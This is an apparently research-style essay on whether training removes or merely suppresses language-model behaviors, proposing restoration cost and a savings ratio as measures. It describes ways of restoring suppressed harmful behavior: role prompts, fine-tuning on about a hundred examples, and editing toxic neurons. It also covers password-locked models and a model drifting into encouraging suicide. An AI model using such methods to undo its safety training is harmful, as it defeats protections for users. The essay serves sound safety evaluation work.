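# Measuring the removal of language-model behaviors by the cost of restoring them

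## How training makes a behavior disappear and how it can return

Developers usually train a language model to stop doing some of the things it would otherwise do, such as insulting people, explaining how to culture a pathogen or agreeing with whatever the user has just claimed. When the training works, the behavior disappears from ordinary use. People then say either that the training removed the behavior or that it merely suppressed it, leaving most of what produces it inside the model. Restoration cost is a proposed alternative to these two labels. It is the smallest amount of some resource (length of prompt, number of training examples, computing power, size of an internal change) that brings the behavior back.

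### What training changes

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a vector of numbers, and these vectors are called activations. Activations depend on the input and exist only while the model runs, whereas the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. A prompt, the text that precedes the model's reply, therefore changes the activations but not the weights.

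In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the network and gradually adjusts its weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. Predicting text well requires more than grammar. Continuing a worked multiplication requires the rules of multiplication, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah note in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, and continuing a forum thread requires some model of the people in it, including their goals and tempers. Forum threads contain insults, and a network that predicts insults well can also write them, because it generates text by drawing from its own predictions.

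The result, a base model, continues documents. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training the same weights further. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of good replies and trains the model to predict them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the second network and trains the model on pairs of a better and a worse reply. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is −log σ(β(r₊ − r₋)) for one pair. r₊ is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for the better reply to the old model's, r₋ is the same for the worse reply, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant.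 The loss falls as the better reply gains on the worse one, but it does not reward erasing whatever produced the worse one.

Unlearning aims to erase knowledge or behavior directly. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines its goal as a system that no longer exhibits or retains the knowledge or behavior found in a chosen set of texts, while performing the same on everything else. In the simplest method, the developer reverses pretraining by changing the weights so that the model predicts those texts worse. Developers can easily check whether the model still exhibits the knowledge or behavior, but not whether it retains it.

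Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a relatively small set of examples, and developers and attackers use the same procedure. A low-rank adapter lets them do it with fewer resources by freezing the original weights and training only a small correction to them. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 adds the product of two thin matrices that hold about 65,500 in total. Subtracting that product restores the original matrix exactly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, mentions that some unlearning methods use adapters. As long as the adapter stays in a separate file, anyone who has both that file and the original weights can undo the unlearning by leaving the adapter out.

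### A model that stops insulting people

Suppose a model insults its users. When someone asks it to correct an essay, it fixes the grammar and calls the writer an idiot. The developer post-trains the model to stop, and no insult appears in ten thousand test conversations. How might someone bring the insults back?

Prompting requires the least access, since a text box is enough. The user might tell the model to play a brutal drill sergeant, or paste in a long transcript of abusive replies for it to continue. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of role prompts on three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) of 27 to 70 billion parameters. The models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked harmful questions plainly, and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time after a prompt cast them as a character likely to comply.

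To fine-tune a model, an attacker needs its weights or access to a company's fine-tuning service. The attacker writes dialogues in which the assistant insults people, then trains the model on them. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which a hundred examples were sometimes enough to undo a model's safety training.

The last way to bring the behavior back is to change the activations. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can pause it partway through its computation, alter the vectors, and let the computation continue. For example, they can add a direction associated with hostile language. This requires no training, and the prompt can be polite.

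Lee and colleagues ran an experiment close to this imaginary case on GPT-2 medium, a model that was small even at the time. Each neuron in the network has a key vector k and a value vector v. It compares the token's current vector x with k, and the better the match, the more of v it adds to x. Some value vectors push the output toward curse words. Training the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text lowered its average toxicity on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, as scored by an automatic classifier. Yet every set of weights, including the value vectors that promote curse words, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training (1 means the same direction). Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in x that kept it away from the keys of the neurons that promote curse words.

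To reverse the effect, Lee and colleagues picked seven toxic neurons out of roughly 98,000 and made their key vectors ten times longer. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and the model predicted text no worse than before. This method edits a few weights by hand, but it belongs with the changes to activations because it works by making the seven neurons respond more strongly to the same input.

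*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) corrects part of this account. The researchers took four models of up to 8 billion parameters as they were before DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their post-DPO activity. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity from DPO. Most of DPO's effect came from small shifts spread across all the neurons. The seven neurons in GPT-2 were therefore an effective way to restore toxic text, even though they were not the main way training had reduced it. An attacker can use any method that restores the output, without reversing what the developer did. The two studies agree on the most important point here, that training left the value vectors almost unchanged.

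### The mask

Results like these have encouraged people to picture post-training as a mask. In this picture, the model keeps its dispositions from pretraining, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways under some conditions, and post-training covers them with polite behavior. In the best-known version, the thing behind the mask is a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from fiction. Marks and colleagues describe the shoggoth view as the claim that the underlying network has goals of its own and only plays the assistant. That claim is much stronger than the claim that old dispositions persist. A tendency to produce the insults could survive training in a network with no goals, and only its survival matters for restoring the behavior.

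Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) state the weaker claim mathematically in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They write the model's probability distribution over sentences as P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the share of P₋ before any prompt. Training against insults makes α small. A prompt that is likelier under P₋ than under P₊ is evidence for P₋ and raises its share. If α is one in a thousand and the prompt is a thousand times likelier under P₋, the two components end up about even. Wolf and colleagues conclude that weakening a behavior through training without eliminating it is not safe against adversarial prompts. Any distribution can be split this way, but the argument assumes that P₋ stays distinct enough from P₊ for a prompt to favor it.

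In actual models, quite a lot carries over from pretraining. Marks and colleagues report that tools for splitting a base model's activations into recognizable features usually still work after post-training. When they left out the formatting that marks a conversation and asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's assistants, for a poem about cats, it continued the text as a fragment of a programming file, much as a base model might. Lu and colleagues found a direction in activation space that separates the assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in base models, where it favors helpful human types such as consultants. They judge that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the assistant character.

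Other observations fit less well. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the opening of a document titled as instructions for making anthrax, with no assistant in it, it changed the subject every time. In another test, Marks and colleagues had the same model finish a user's sentence about a coin flip that would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. It assigned 88% probability to the outcome that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other, whereas its base model typically split such flips about evenly. Masking only the assistant's lines would not produce either result. The essay also cites Donoway and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned small models on chess puzzles and found that they seem to have acquired abilities from scratch. If fine-tuning can create abilities, it might also remove existing ones, though the chess result does not show that it does. Marks and colleagues do not think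 their observations settle the matter, and that seems right.

Much of safety practice depends on whether training removes a behavior or only masks it. A company that publishes a model's weights also publishes any dispositions still in them, and it cannot recall the files. Tests before release mostly sample ordinary outputs, where a masked disposition would not show. The behavior can also return without an attacker. For example, Lu and colleagues saw models drift away from the assistant character in simulated conversations about emotional distress or the nature of AI. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a distressed user's thoughts of suicide.

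### Knowledge, capability and tendency

"The insults are gone" can mean several things, because a developer can aim at different targets.

| Target | In the insulting model | In a model trained on biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Which words wound, and whom | Facts about dangerous pathogens |
| Capability | Composing a cutting insult on request | Planning an experiment that would work |
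| Tendency | Insulting people who only wanted help | Giving the plan to anyone who requests it |

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes the lower two rows as what a system can do (capability) and what it tends to do (propensity). Propensity, tendency and disposition mean much the same thing. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) turns the distinction into a measurement model. For a capability, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, θ is the strength of the tendency, and the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only while θ lies between a lower and an upper limit. In the example, an assistant so averse to rude words that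 it cannot write a villain's dialogue or label abuse for a moderation team is outside those limits. Its developer wants the tendency to be low and the other two rows of the table to stay intact.

A test of one target, such as capability, gives little evidence about another, such as propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025), which examines what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely decoupled from safety propensity. Propensities can also change without training. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* describes using system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, to shift a model along a propensity scale from −3 to +3. Removing knowledge may not remove a capability either. Barez and colleagues warn that a model that has lost particular facts about chemical synthesis may rebuild the capability by recombining harmless knowledge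 it kept.

The same hundred examples can therefore show different things, depending on the behavior they restore. If they restore a tendency to insult, this doesn't show that the tendency had survived, because the model could write insults all along and one that had never insulted anyone might pick up the habit just as fast. But if they restore knowledge of a whole field of chemistry that the examples themselves don't contain, that knowledge was still in the weights.

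### An answer in words or in numbers

Even in a very small network whose every part is visible, it can be hard to tell whether training has removed a behavior or only suppressed it. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a network that compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs the features, and trained it to stop reporting one of them. When the compressing part stayed fixed, resetting a single number in the output layer raised the network's ability to detect the feature from 0.504 to 0.820, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the compressing part could learn as fast as the rest, the same reset gave 0.501, and a simple linear detector that read the four internal numbers did hardly better. More flexible detectors still found traces of the feature. The conclusion therefore depended on the method used to look for the feature, and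 nobody has methods this complete for a large language model.

People still want a yes-or-no answer about whether a behavior has been removed, partly because of privacy law. Barez and colleagues observe that legal frameworks assume deletion is binary, while technically it lies on a continuous spectrum. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* offers a way to connect the two. Its gold standard for complete removal of a capability is that restoring it should cost about as much as creating it in a model that never had it. It also counts anything that raises the cost of restoration as a reduction in risk, particularly for models whose weights stay private. On this view, "removed" means the far end of a scale, and the useful answer for the developer of the insulting model is a number with a unit. Alternatively, removal may differ in kind from making a behavior very costly to restore,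 in which case even a very large number would not tell the developer whether the behavior had been removed.

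## Whether removal and suppression are two kinds or two ends of a scale

The developer of the insulting model has ten thousand test conversations without an insult. Whether the behavior has been removed depends partly on the network and partly on the meaning of "removed", which researchers use in at least four senses.

### Four senses of "removed"

In the weakest sense, a behavior is gone when the model no longer shows it in ordinary use. The insulting model meets this standard, and a developer who only worries about accidental rudeness to customers might reasonably accept it as sufficient.

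In the strictest sense, removal means that the weights hold no trace of the behavior. The insulting model does not meet this standard, and its developer should not want it to, because it still has to be able to write a villain's dialogue. The standard is also hard to check, because the result can depend on the detector, as it did in the small network that Samanta and colleagues built.

Another sense of removal, common in privacy research, compares the model with one that never learned the behavior. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that exact unlearning requires the same weights that retraining without the data would have produced, while approximate unlearning requires only similar outputs. Safety researchers call the comparison model an oracle, meaning a model trained on the same data minus everything directly related to the unwanted capability.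 An oracle for the insulting model would need training on internet text without abuse, so the developer would have to build it at great expense or guess how it would behave.

Finally, a behavior can count as gone if no intervention in a stated class brings it back. The class might be prompts of up to 2,000 tokens, or fine-tuning on up to 500 examples.

| Sense of "removed" | Check on the insulting model | Likely result |
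| --- | --- | --- |
| No longer shown | Sample ordinary conversations | Passes |
| No trace in the weights | Search the network for whatever produces insults | Fails |
| As if never learned | Compare with a model that never read abuse | Unknown until someone builds that model |
| Not recoverable by a stated class | Try role prompts, then fine-tuning | Depends on the class, but role prompts may well be enough |

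A model can meet either of the last two standards without meeting the other. A model that has never read an insult might learn to insult people from a hundred abusive dialogues, so it would fail a test that allows 500 examples even though it had nothing to recover. A company whose users can only send prompts might train its model against role prompts until no prompt works, while everything that produces the insults stays in the weights. Defining removal by the effort of first teaching combines the two standards, because it measures the effort an intervention takes and compares it with the effort needed to teach the behavior to a model that never learned it.

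### Dispositions that never show

Philosophers face a version of this problem when they analyze dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass or the toxicity of a poison. On the simplest analysis, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way when exposed to the stimulus. By this standard, the retrained model is not disposed to insult people who ask for help with an essay.

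C. B. Martin found counterexamples to the analysis, and *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) gives one in which a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and will make it unbreakable the moment anyone strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but Lewis counts it as fragile because it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line. He calls a disposition finkish if testing it would make it vanish. The lack of a disposition can also be finkish. Martin imagined a device that makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it, so the wire passes a test for being live although it was dead until the test began.

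The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) credits Johnston and Bird with a different counterexample, in which packing material keeps a glass from breaking but leaves its structure unchanged. Johnston calls the packing a mask, and Bird calls it an antidote. According to Bird's *Antidotes all the way down?* (2004), a fink removes the disposition's causal basis, the property that would combine with the stimulus to produce the response, while an antidote leaves the basis in place and interferes with the other conditions it needs. An irascible man who takes a fast-acting drug to make himself placid when he feels his temper rising has a finkish temper, but if he bites his tongue instead, he remains irascible throughout.

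Training GPT-2 with DPO seems to have suppressed its cursing rather than removed it, since the neurons that promote curse words were still there and only less active. A polite prompt cannot remove a behavior's causal basis in the weights, because a prompt doesn't change the weights.

However, the comparison is weak in one respect, because packing material is outside the glass, while post-training changes the model itself. Handfield and Bird's *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* argues that a person does not have a merely masked disposition to follow a rule when some of the interfering dispositions are intrinsic to the person and relatively permanent. By the same reasoning, the retrained model has no hidden disposition to insult essay writers, even if most of what once produced the insults is still there. Lewis's own analysis is more permissive, since he accepts that two different intrinsic properties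 can make one object both disposed to break when struck and disposed not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a continuing dispute over such internal interference.

I doubt that much about language models depends on who wins.

Both sides can agree that the model is disposed to insult people when a prompt casts it as a drill sergeant. Lewis suspects that whether we call a disposition masked or describe it more precisely may be only "a difference between styles of book-keeping".

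The precise description still has to be one that somebody can write down. Bird uses poisons to show why this is difficult. Dimercaprol counteracts arsenic but not cobra venom. If a cobra bites and kills someone who has taken dimercaprol, a disposition to kill "in the absence of any antidote to any poison" cannot explain the death, because an antidote to some poison was present. Nor could anyone list all the antidotes. Similarly, training a model to refuse plain requests for insults may do nothing against the drill-sergeant prompt, so a disposition to insult people in the absence of every safeguard would not explain the insults that follow. A useful claim has to name particular conditions, as a claim about a stated class of interventions does.

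Dispositions also come in degrees. One glass can be more fragile than another, but "it would break if struck" is either true or false of each. *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (Manley and Wasserman, 2008) lists such comparisons among the problems for analyses that define dispositions by conditionals. It proposes instead that an object is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs, with each case specified in every causally relevant detail. Context helps determine what proportion is suitable. Fragility can therefore be a matter of degree even though "fragile" also works as a yes-or-no word.

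The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that proportions of infinitely many cases, weighted by several factors, are very hard to make sense of. Part of this objection doesn't apply to language models, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. But nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give each one. Even a good measure of proportion would differ from restoration cost. If a model insults people only after a secret three-word password, the proportion of conversations with insults is practically zero, but typing those three words is enough to restore the behavior.

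### The argument for grading

In 1885, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published a way of grading memory. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then learned them again. He usually relearned a list faster than he had first learned it, even when he could no longer recite it, and he used the share of work saved to measure what he had retained. He saved about a third after a day and about a fifth after a month. He did not have to decide whether he had forgotten a list or merely failed to recall it. The savings ratio for language models measures the share of work that is not saved, by dividing the work of restoring a behavior by the work of teaching it to a comparable model that never had it.

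The argument for treating models the same way has three premises. Every test of removal is an attempt to restore the behavior, attempts differ in cost, and no particular cost naturally separates suppressed behaviors from removed ones. If all three hold, evaluators should report the cost at which the behavior came back or, if it didn't, the highest cost at which attempts failed.

The premise about tests is too strong. A researcher can look for the causal basis directly, for example by comparing value vectors before and after training, as in the GPT-2 study. A developer whose records show that a model's training data contained no Korean also has good evidence about the model's Korean before anyone tries to elicit any. People mostly learn that glasses are fragile in the same way, by knowing what they are made of.

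Some attempts at restoration are also poor tests. Fine-tuning a model on insults may create the disposition it was supposed to detect, as Martin's device does with the dead wire. Ebbinghaus's method deals with this by comparing how much training different models need. Any model might eventually learn to insult people, so there is evidence that something remained only if the model learns faster than one that never had the habit.

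Attempts to restore a behavior differ in the effort they take, but not all on one scale, because prompt tokens, training examples and changes to activations have no common unit. A model can also be hard to attack in one way and easy in another. Lee and colleagues found this even among fine-tuning attacks. RepNoise, a defense that adds noise to a model's internal representation of the unwanted material, held up better against some attacks than against one that slightly shrank and perturbed the weights before retraining.

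Katz and Sandroni see the same difficulty in law, where courts mostly face cases that are neither clear instances of a legal concept nor clear non-instances. They argue that courts generally cannot give a case that is 60% of the way there 60% of the treatment, because in-between cases cannot be put in order, and that courts therefore choose one side or the other. This is a good objection to a single percentage for how removed a behavior is. It is a much weaker objection to reporting separately how much of each intervention is needed to restore the behavior, since a thousand examples is plainly more than a hundred of the same kind.

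The premise about boundaries is the weakest, because the scale has at least one point that isn't arbitrary: the amount of training needed to teach the behavior to an oracle. A model that needs less training than this to regain the behavior still benefits from its earlier training, while one that needs the full amount does not. The scale may extend past this point, because a developer might make a behavior harder to teach than it was the first time. The point also varies with the behavior, since Korean takes far more training than insults do. Defenders of the two-way split can still fairly ask whether something changes there.

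### Matching a model that never learned

The best evidence for a difference in kind comes from an experiment by Lee and colleagues (not the group that studied GPT-2). They tested whether a model that behaves like an oracle also relearns like one. They trained a reference model of about 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle of the same design on the English alone. In a second version, with models of about 300 million parameters, they trained the reference model on all four arithmetic operations and the oracle on only addition and subtraction.

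They then used distillation to train two student models to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher, the oracle. One student was the reference model, which could already predict Korean text, and the other started from random weights. Both trained on English and Korean text to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence for each token, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the oracle's probability for a possible next token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it fell toward zero for both students.

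Finally, Lee and colleagues tried to teach Korean to the oracle and both students, training each for 500 steps. That is about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean in the reference model's original training. They tried ten learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and recorded the best result for the attacker at each point. The former reference model recovered its Korean quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned about as slowly as the oracle. The arithmetic models, retrained on about 2 million tokens, showed the same pattern, and the pattern held at every learning rate.

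The two students started from different weights but had nearly identical outputs, so Korean would have seemed equally absent from both in a test of ordinary outputs. This agreement covers text similar to the training data, not every possible prompt, and the models are tiny by current standards. Even so, the experiment shows that oracle-like outputs do not guarantee that a model is as hard to retrain as an oracle.

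It also supports the strongest version of the binary view, in which suppression leaves a behavior's causal basis in place but stops it from having its usual effect, while removal leaves no basis. Restoration cost is then only a sign of whether the basis remains, and the two students differ in kind whatever their restoration costs. One of the paper's authors took roughly this position in a later post, calling suppression and removal fundamentally different. He argued that a network does not store capabilities as separate pieces that training can cut out, since the same weights support many behaviors, and that unlearning that uses little compute disconnects a behavior from its outputs without rebuilding the underlying mechanism.

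The paper's other results are less clear-cut. Lee and colleagues took the model that knew Korean, applied ordinary unlearning methods to it, and distilled the results into students with random weights. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over the vocabulary. It raised the model's loss on Korean text from 3.5 to 12.4, close to the 12.5 or so that uniform guessing would give, while the loss on English barely moved. Another method, GradDiff, directly trains the model to predict Korean badly, and it raised the loss to 35.1. Ignorance alone hardly explains predictions so much worse than guessing, so although this model no longer showed its Korean, it did not resemble a model that had never learned any.

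Both models relearned Korean quickly, but their distilled students relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as an oracle. Distillation worked less well when the unlearning had gone badly. In arithmetic, the RMU method left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the operations it was supposed to lose. Its student was less resistant to relearning than the other students.

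Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before distilling it. The method, UNDO, sets the student's starting weights to

θ = (1 − α)θₛ + αβN,

where θₛ stands for the weights of the unlearned model, N is random noise, β scales the noise, and α controls how much of the old network the student loses. With α at 0, the student starts from the unlearned model, and with α and β both at 1, it starts from random weights. The researchers varied α from 0.1 to 0.8 with β at 0.1, and repaired each damaged model by distillation until it recovered at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the material it should keep, or had gone once through the pretraining data.

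More damage slowed relearning but increased the compute needed for repair. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly linearly with damage, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, the improvement became meaningful only at an α of about 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

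UNDO did less well on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, where the unwanted material was hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. It slowed relearning, but an α of 0.25 reduced the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 0.55 to 0.49. An α of 0.6 reduced it to 0.25, the level of random guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to the short repair, which distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train the model originally. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it with a longer run.

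### Whether two words are enough

Intermediate cases are not enough to make the word "removed" meaningless. Some men are bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from men with thin hair. Here too there are clear cases: the oracle never had any Korean, and the reference model that matched its outputs clearly had kept something. But people seldom argue about such cases. They argue about a model that has gone through some unlearning and resists some attacks, and describing its behavior as "removed" or "suppressed" hides what they most need to know.

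A better reply is empirical. If restoring a behavior always took either far less training than first teaching it or nearly as much, using two words would lose very little information. The oracle-matching experiment showed this pattern, as one model relearned quickly and two relearned slowly. But UNDO produced results across the range between them by varying a single setting, so there is no gap in what is possible, at least for Korean in a small network. Results could still cluster in practice if developers use only very light methods or complete retraining, but two synthetic tasks cannot settle that.

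The argument from mechanism is harder to answer. A suppressed behavior is easy to restore because the weights already contain most of what it needs, and reporting the cost of restoring it does not replace that explanation. But the weights can lose only part of what the behavior needs. UNDO removes a chosen fraction of the old weights, and the later post likewise discusses how much damage is sufficient. The fact that the cost has a cause therefore does not show that there are only two kinds of case.

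Knowing the mechanism does allow predictions about untried attacks, which a single restoration cost does not. If the developer of the insulting model finds that the neurons behind the insults are intact, she has reason to expect that changing the activations will bring the insults back, even after every prompt has failed. If she knows only that prompting failed, she has little basis for guessing how much fine-tuning it would take to restore them.

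## Defining restoration cost

Suppose the developer of the insulting model reports that the insults come back after fine-tuning on 300 examples. To check that figure or compare it with another model's, readers need to know how often the model insulted people after the fine-tuning, whether it could still correct an essay, and what else the developer had tried. A definition of restoration cost has to settle these three points in advance.

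Write θ for the model's weights, i for an intervention (a prompt, a fine-tuning run or a change to the activations) and i(θ) for the model with that intervention in place. The restoration cost is

R(θ) = min { r(i) : i ∈ K, s(i(θ)) ≥ τ, a(i(θ)) ≥ κ }.

K is the intervention class, the set of interventions that count, and r(i) is the amount of the chosen resource that intervention i uses. The function s scores the behavior, for example as the share of 200 test essays for which the model insults the writer, and τ is the threshold this score must reach. The function a is the model's score on a test of general ability, and κ is the lowest acceptable score. If no intervention in K meets both thresholds, the restoration cost is infinite. The definition takes a minimum rather than an average because one intervention that uses little of the resource is enough to restore the behavior, even if many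 others use far more.

### How each choice changes the answer

Adding interventions to the class of allowed interventions can lower the restoration cost but never raise it, because everything that worked before is still allowed. For example, a model's removed insults may look impossible to restore with plain requests alone, but a dozen tokens about a drill sergeant may be enough if role prompts are allowed. The class should leave out interventions that supply the behavior themselves, such as a prompt telling the model to write "you idiot" after every correction.

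The choice of resource matters even within one class. Training for twenty passes over 100 dialogues takes about as much compute as training for one pass over 2,000 dialogues of the same length. If both runs restore the insults, their restoration costs are about equal when measured in compute, but the first run's cost is one-twentieth of the second's when measured in examples.

A behavior's restoration cost can be small if the threshold is modest and infinite if the threshold is full performance. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then used fine-tuning to recover the hidden ability without it. On one task, writing critiques, fine-tuning took effect after few examples, but the model never did as well as it did with the password. In *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (2022), Chundawat,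 Tarun and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers, which sometimes regained much of their lost accuracy in very few steps but took a long time to regain all of it. They therefore count a network as having relearned once it comes within 5–10% of its original accuracy. They warn that a wider margin would make all the scores similar and a much narrower one would make them unstable.

Without an ability constraint, an attacker could train the model to answer "idiot" to everything and claim to have restored the behavior. The relearning test in *UnAct* (2026), a paper on making image classifiers forget a class of images, mixes in images from other classes so that a network cannot succeed by putting every image in the forgotten class. Even so, when the test used only one image of the forgotten class per step, the comparison network's accuracy on the other classes fell to 40.6% or lower,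 and *UnAct* draws no conclusion from those runs.

The model must also still work before anyone tries to restore a behavior. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, looked for ways to make a small language model forget invented facts. One harsh recipe made models that had learned a fact almost indistinguishable from models that had not, but only by reducing both to guessing. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, reached about 1,900. Zhou discarded the recipe because relearning speeds would be meaningless in a model that had stopped working.

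### The savings ratio

Korean takes more training than insults do, so 300 examples might be a high cost for one and a low cost for the other. The savings ratio corrects for this in the way Ebbinghaus did for memory, by dividing by the cost of first learning:

savings ratio = R(θ) / R(θ₀),

where θ₀ is a comparable model that never had the behavior, and the class, resource, threshold and ability constraint are the same for both. A ratio near 0 means that the model kept most of what it needed, while a ratio near 1 corresponds to "removed" in the yes-or-no sense.

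Unlearning researchers already use a version of this ratio. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists relearning time as a standard metric that is easy to understand but weak as an evaluation. Chundawat and colleagues divide the unlearned network's relearning time by that of a network trained from scratch without the forgotten data, and call the result the Anamnesis Index. Values far below 1 mean that the unlearned network retains information about that data. They also treat values far above 1 as suspicious, because unlearning may have changed the network so drastically that an observer could tell something had been unlearned.

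Chundawat and colleagues' results also show how the ratio can fail. The index was 211 and 212 for two networks, which they explain by noting that the comparison network reached the target in a single pass through the data, making the denominator tiny. A less obvious failure is that one network that was supposed to forget a handwritten digit still recognized it 99.37% of the time, yet had a perfect index of 1. This is probably because both networks reached the target within the smallest interval the researchers counted. Insults might well cause the same problem, since a model may also need very little training to learn them in the first place.

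*UnAct* reports a clearer result. After five steps, each with five images of the forgotten class, accuracy on that class was 87.3% for networks unlearned with the paper's own method, 33.6% for a rival method and 0.0% for networks retrained without the class. For any accuracy threshold up to 33.6%, both unlearning methods therefore have a savings ratio below 1, though these figures are not enough to determine how far below.

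Choosing θ₀ is hard because a model can lack a behavior and still be familiar with related material. Zhou's experiment separates kinds of familiarity using 576 invented facts and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each fact, one version of the model learned the right answer. A control version saw the same names, answers and sentence patterns but never the fact itself, and a third version learned a wrong answer to the same question. Zhou then trained every version on a stream of new facts and, partway through, retrained each on the original fact. To measure the cost of learning from nothing, Zhou used a pool of facts that no version had seen.

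A model needed about 18% fewer updates to relearn a fact it had once learned than to learn one it had never seen. In a rerun with all three versions, the saving was 19% relative to the control and 24% relative to the version with the wrong answer. Zhou treats the larger figure as an upper limit, since a competing answer may interfere with learning the right one. The insulting model requires a similar choice of comparison. Because it was trained to respond politely instead, it could be compared with a model that has never insulted anyone or with one that has also been trained to be polite, and the two comparisons could give different ratios.

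These savings are modest, and they come from ordinary forgetting in one small model, not from safety training. The forgetting was also partial, so the model that had learned a fact was still ahead of the control when retraining began. Its advantage in learning speed remained after a statistical adjustment for this head start.

Researchers also have to put equal effort into tuning the retrained model and the comparison model. If they try ten learning rates on the retrained model but only one on the comparison model, they will probably overestimate the cost of first learning, making the savings ratio too low.

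### Task complexity

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common unit for prompt tokens, examples and activation changes, the length in bits of a computer program. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that post-training mostly brings it to the surface. Its supporters had argued that a few examples, a few changed parameters or a good prompt is enough to adapt a model. The paper treats all of these as ways of writing a short program.

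They define a task T as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs and a function that scores each answer. A program's score on the task, score_T(P), is its average over inputs drawn from the distribution. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }.

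The conditional version lets the program read the weights of a model, which do not count toward its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to the task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that a program of at most b bits is enough to get a score of δ using the model. A program that solves school math problems with 90% accuracy would presumably be enormous if it had to include everything needed to understand English. If it could use a language model's weights, it might need only a few instructions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues leave open how few would count as superficial, because they see no principled place to draw the line.

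Conditional task complexity has the same form as restoration cost, with all programs as the class, program length as the resource and δ as the threshold. It doesn't include a separate ability constraint.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure a program's length by counting the bits in a Python script and any files it needs, excluding standard software libraries. The program stores a prompt compressed by arithmetic coding, which uses the model's own predictions and takes about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p. A token with probability 1/2 therefore takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. The program stores an adapter's trained numbers at 16 bits each.

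When restoration uses fine-tuning examples, the program stores them in compressed form and repeats the training when it runs. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain this with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical models and the same list of questions. Alice compresses the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob. Both then train on it in exactly the same way, and Alice compresses the next answer using the updated model. At the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights.

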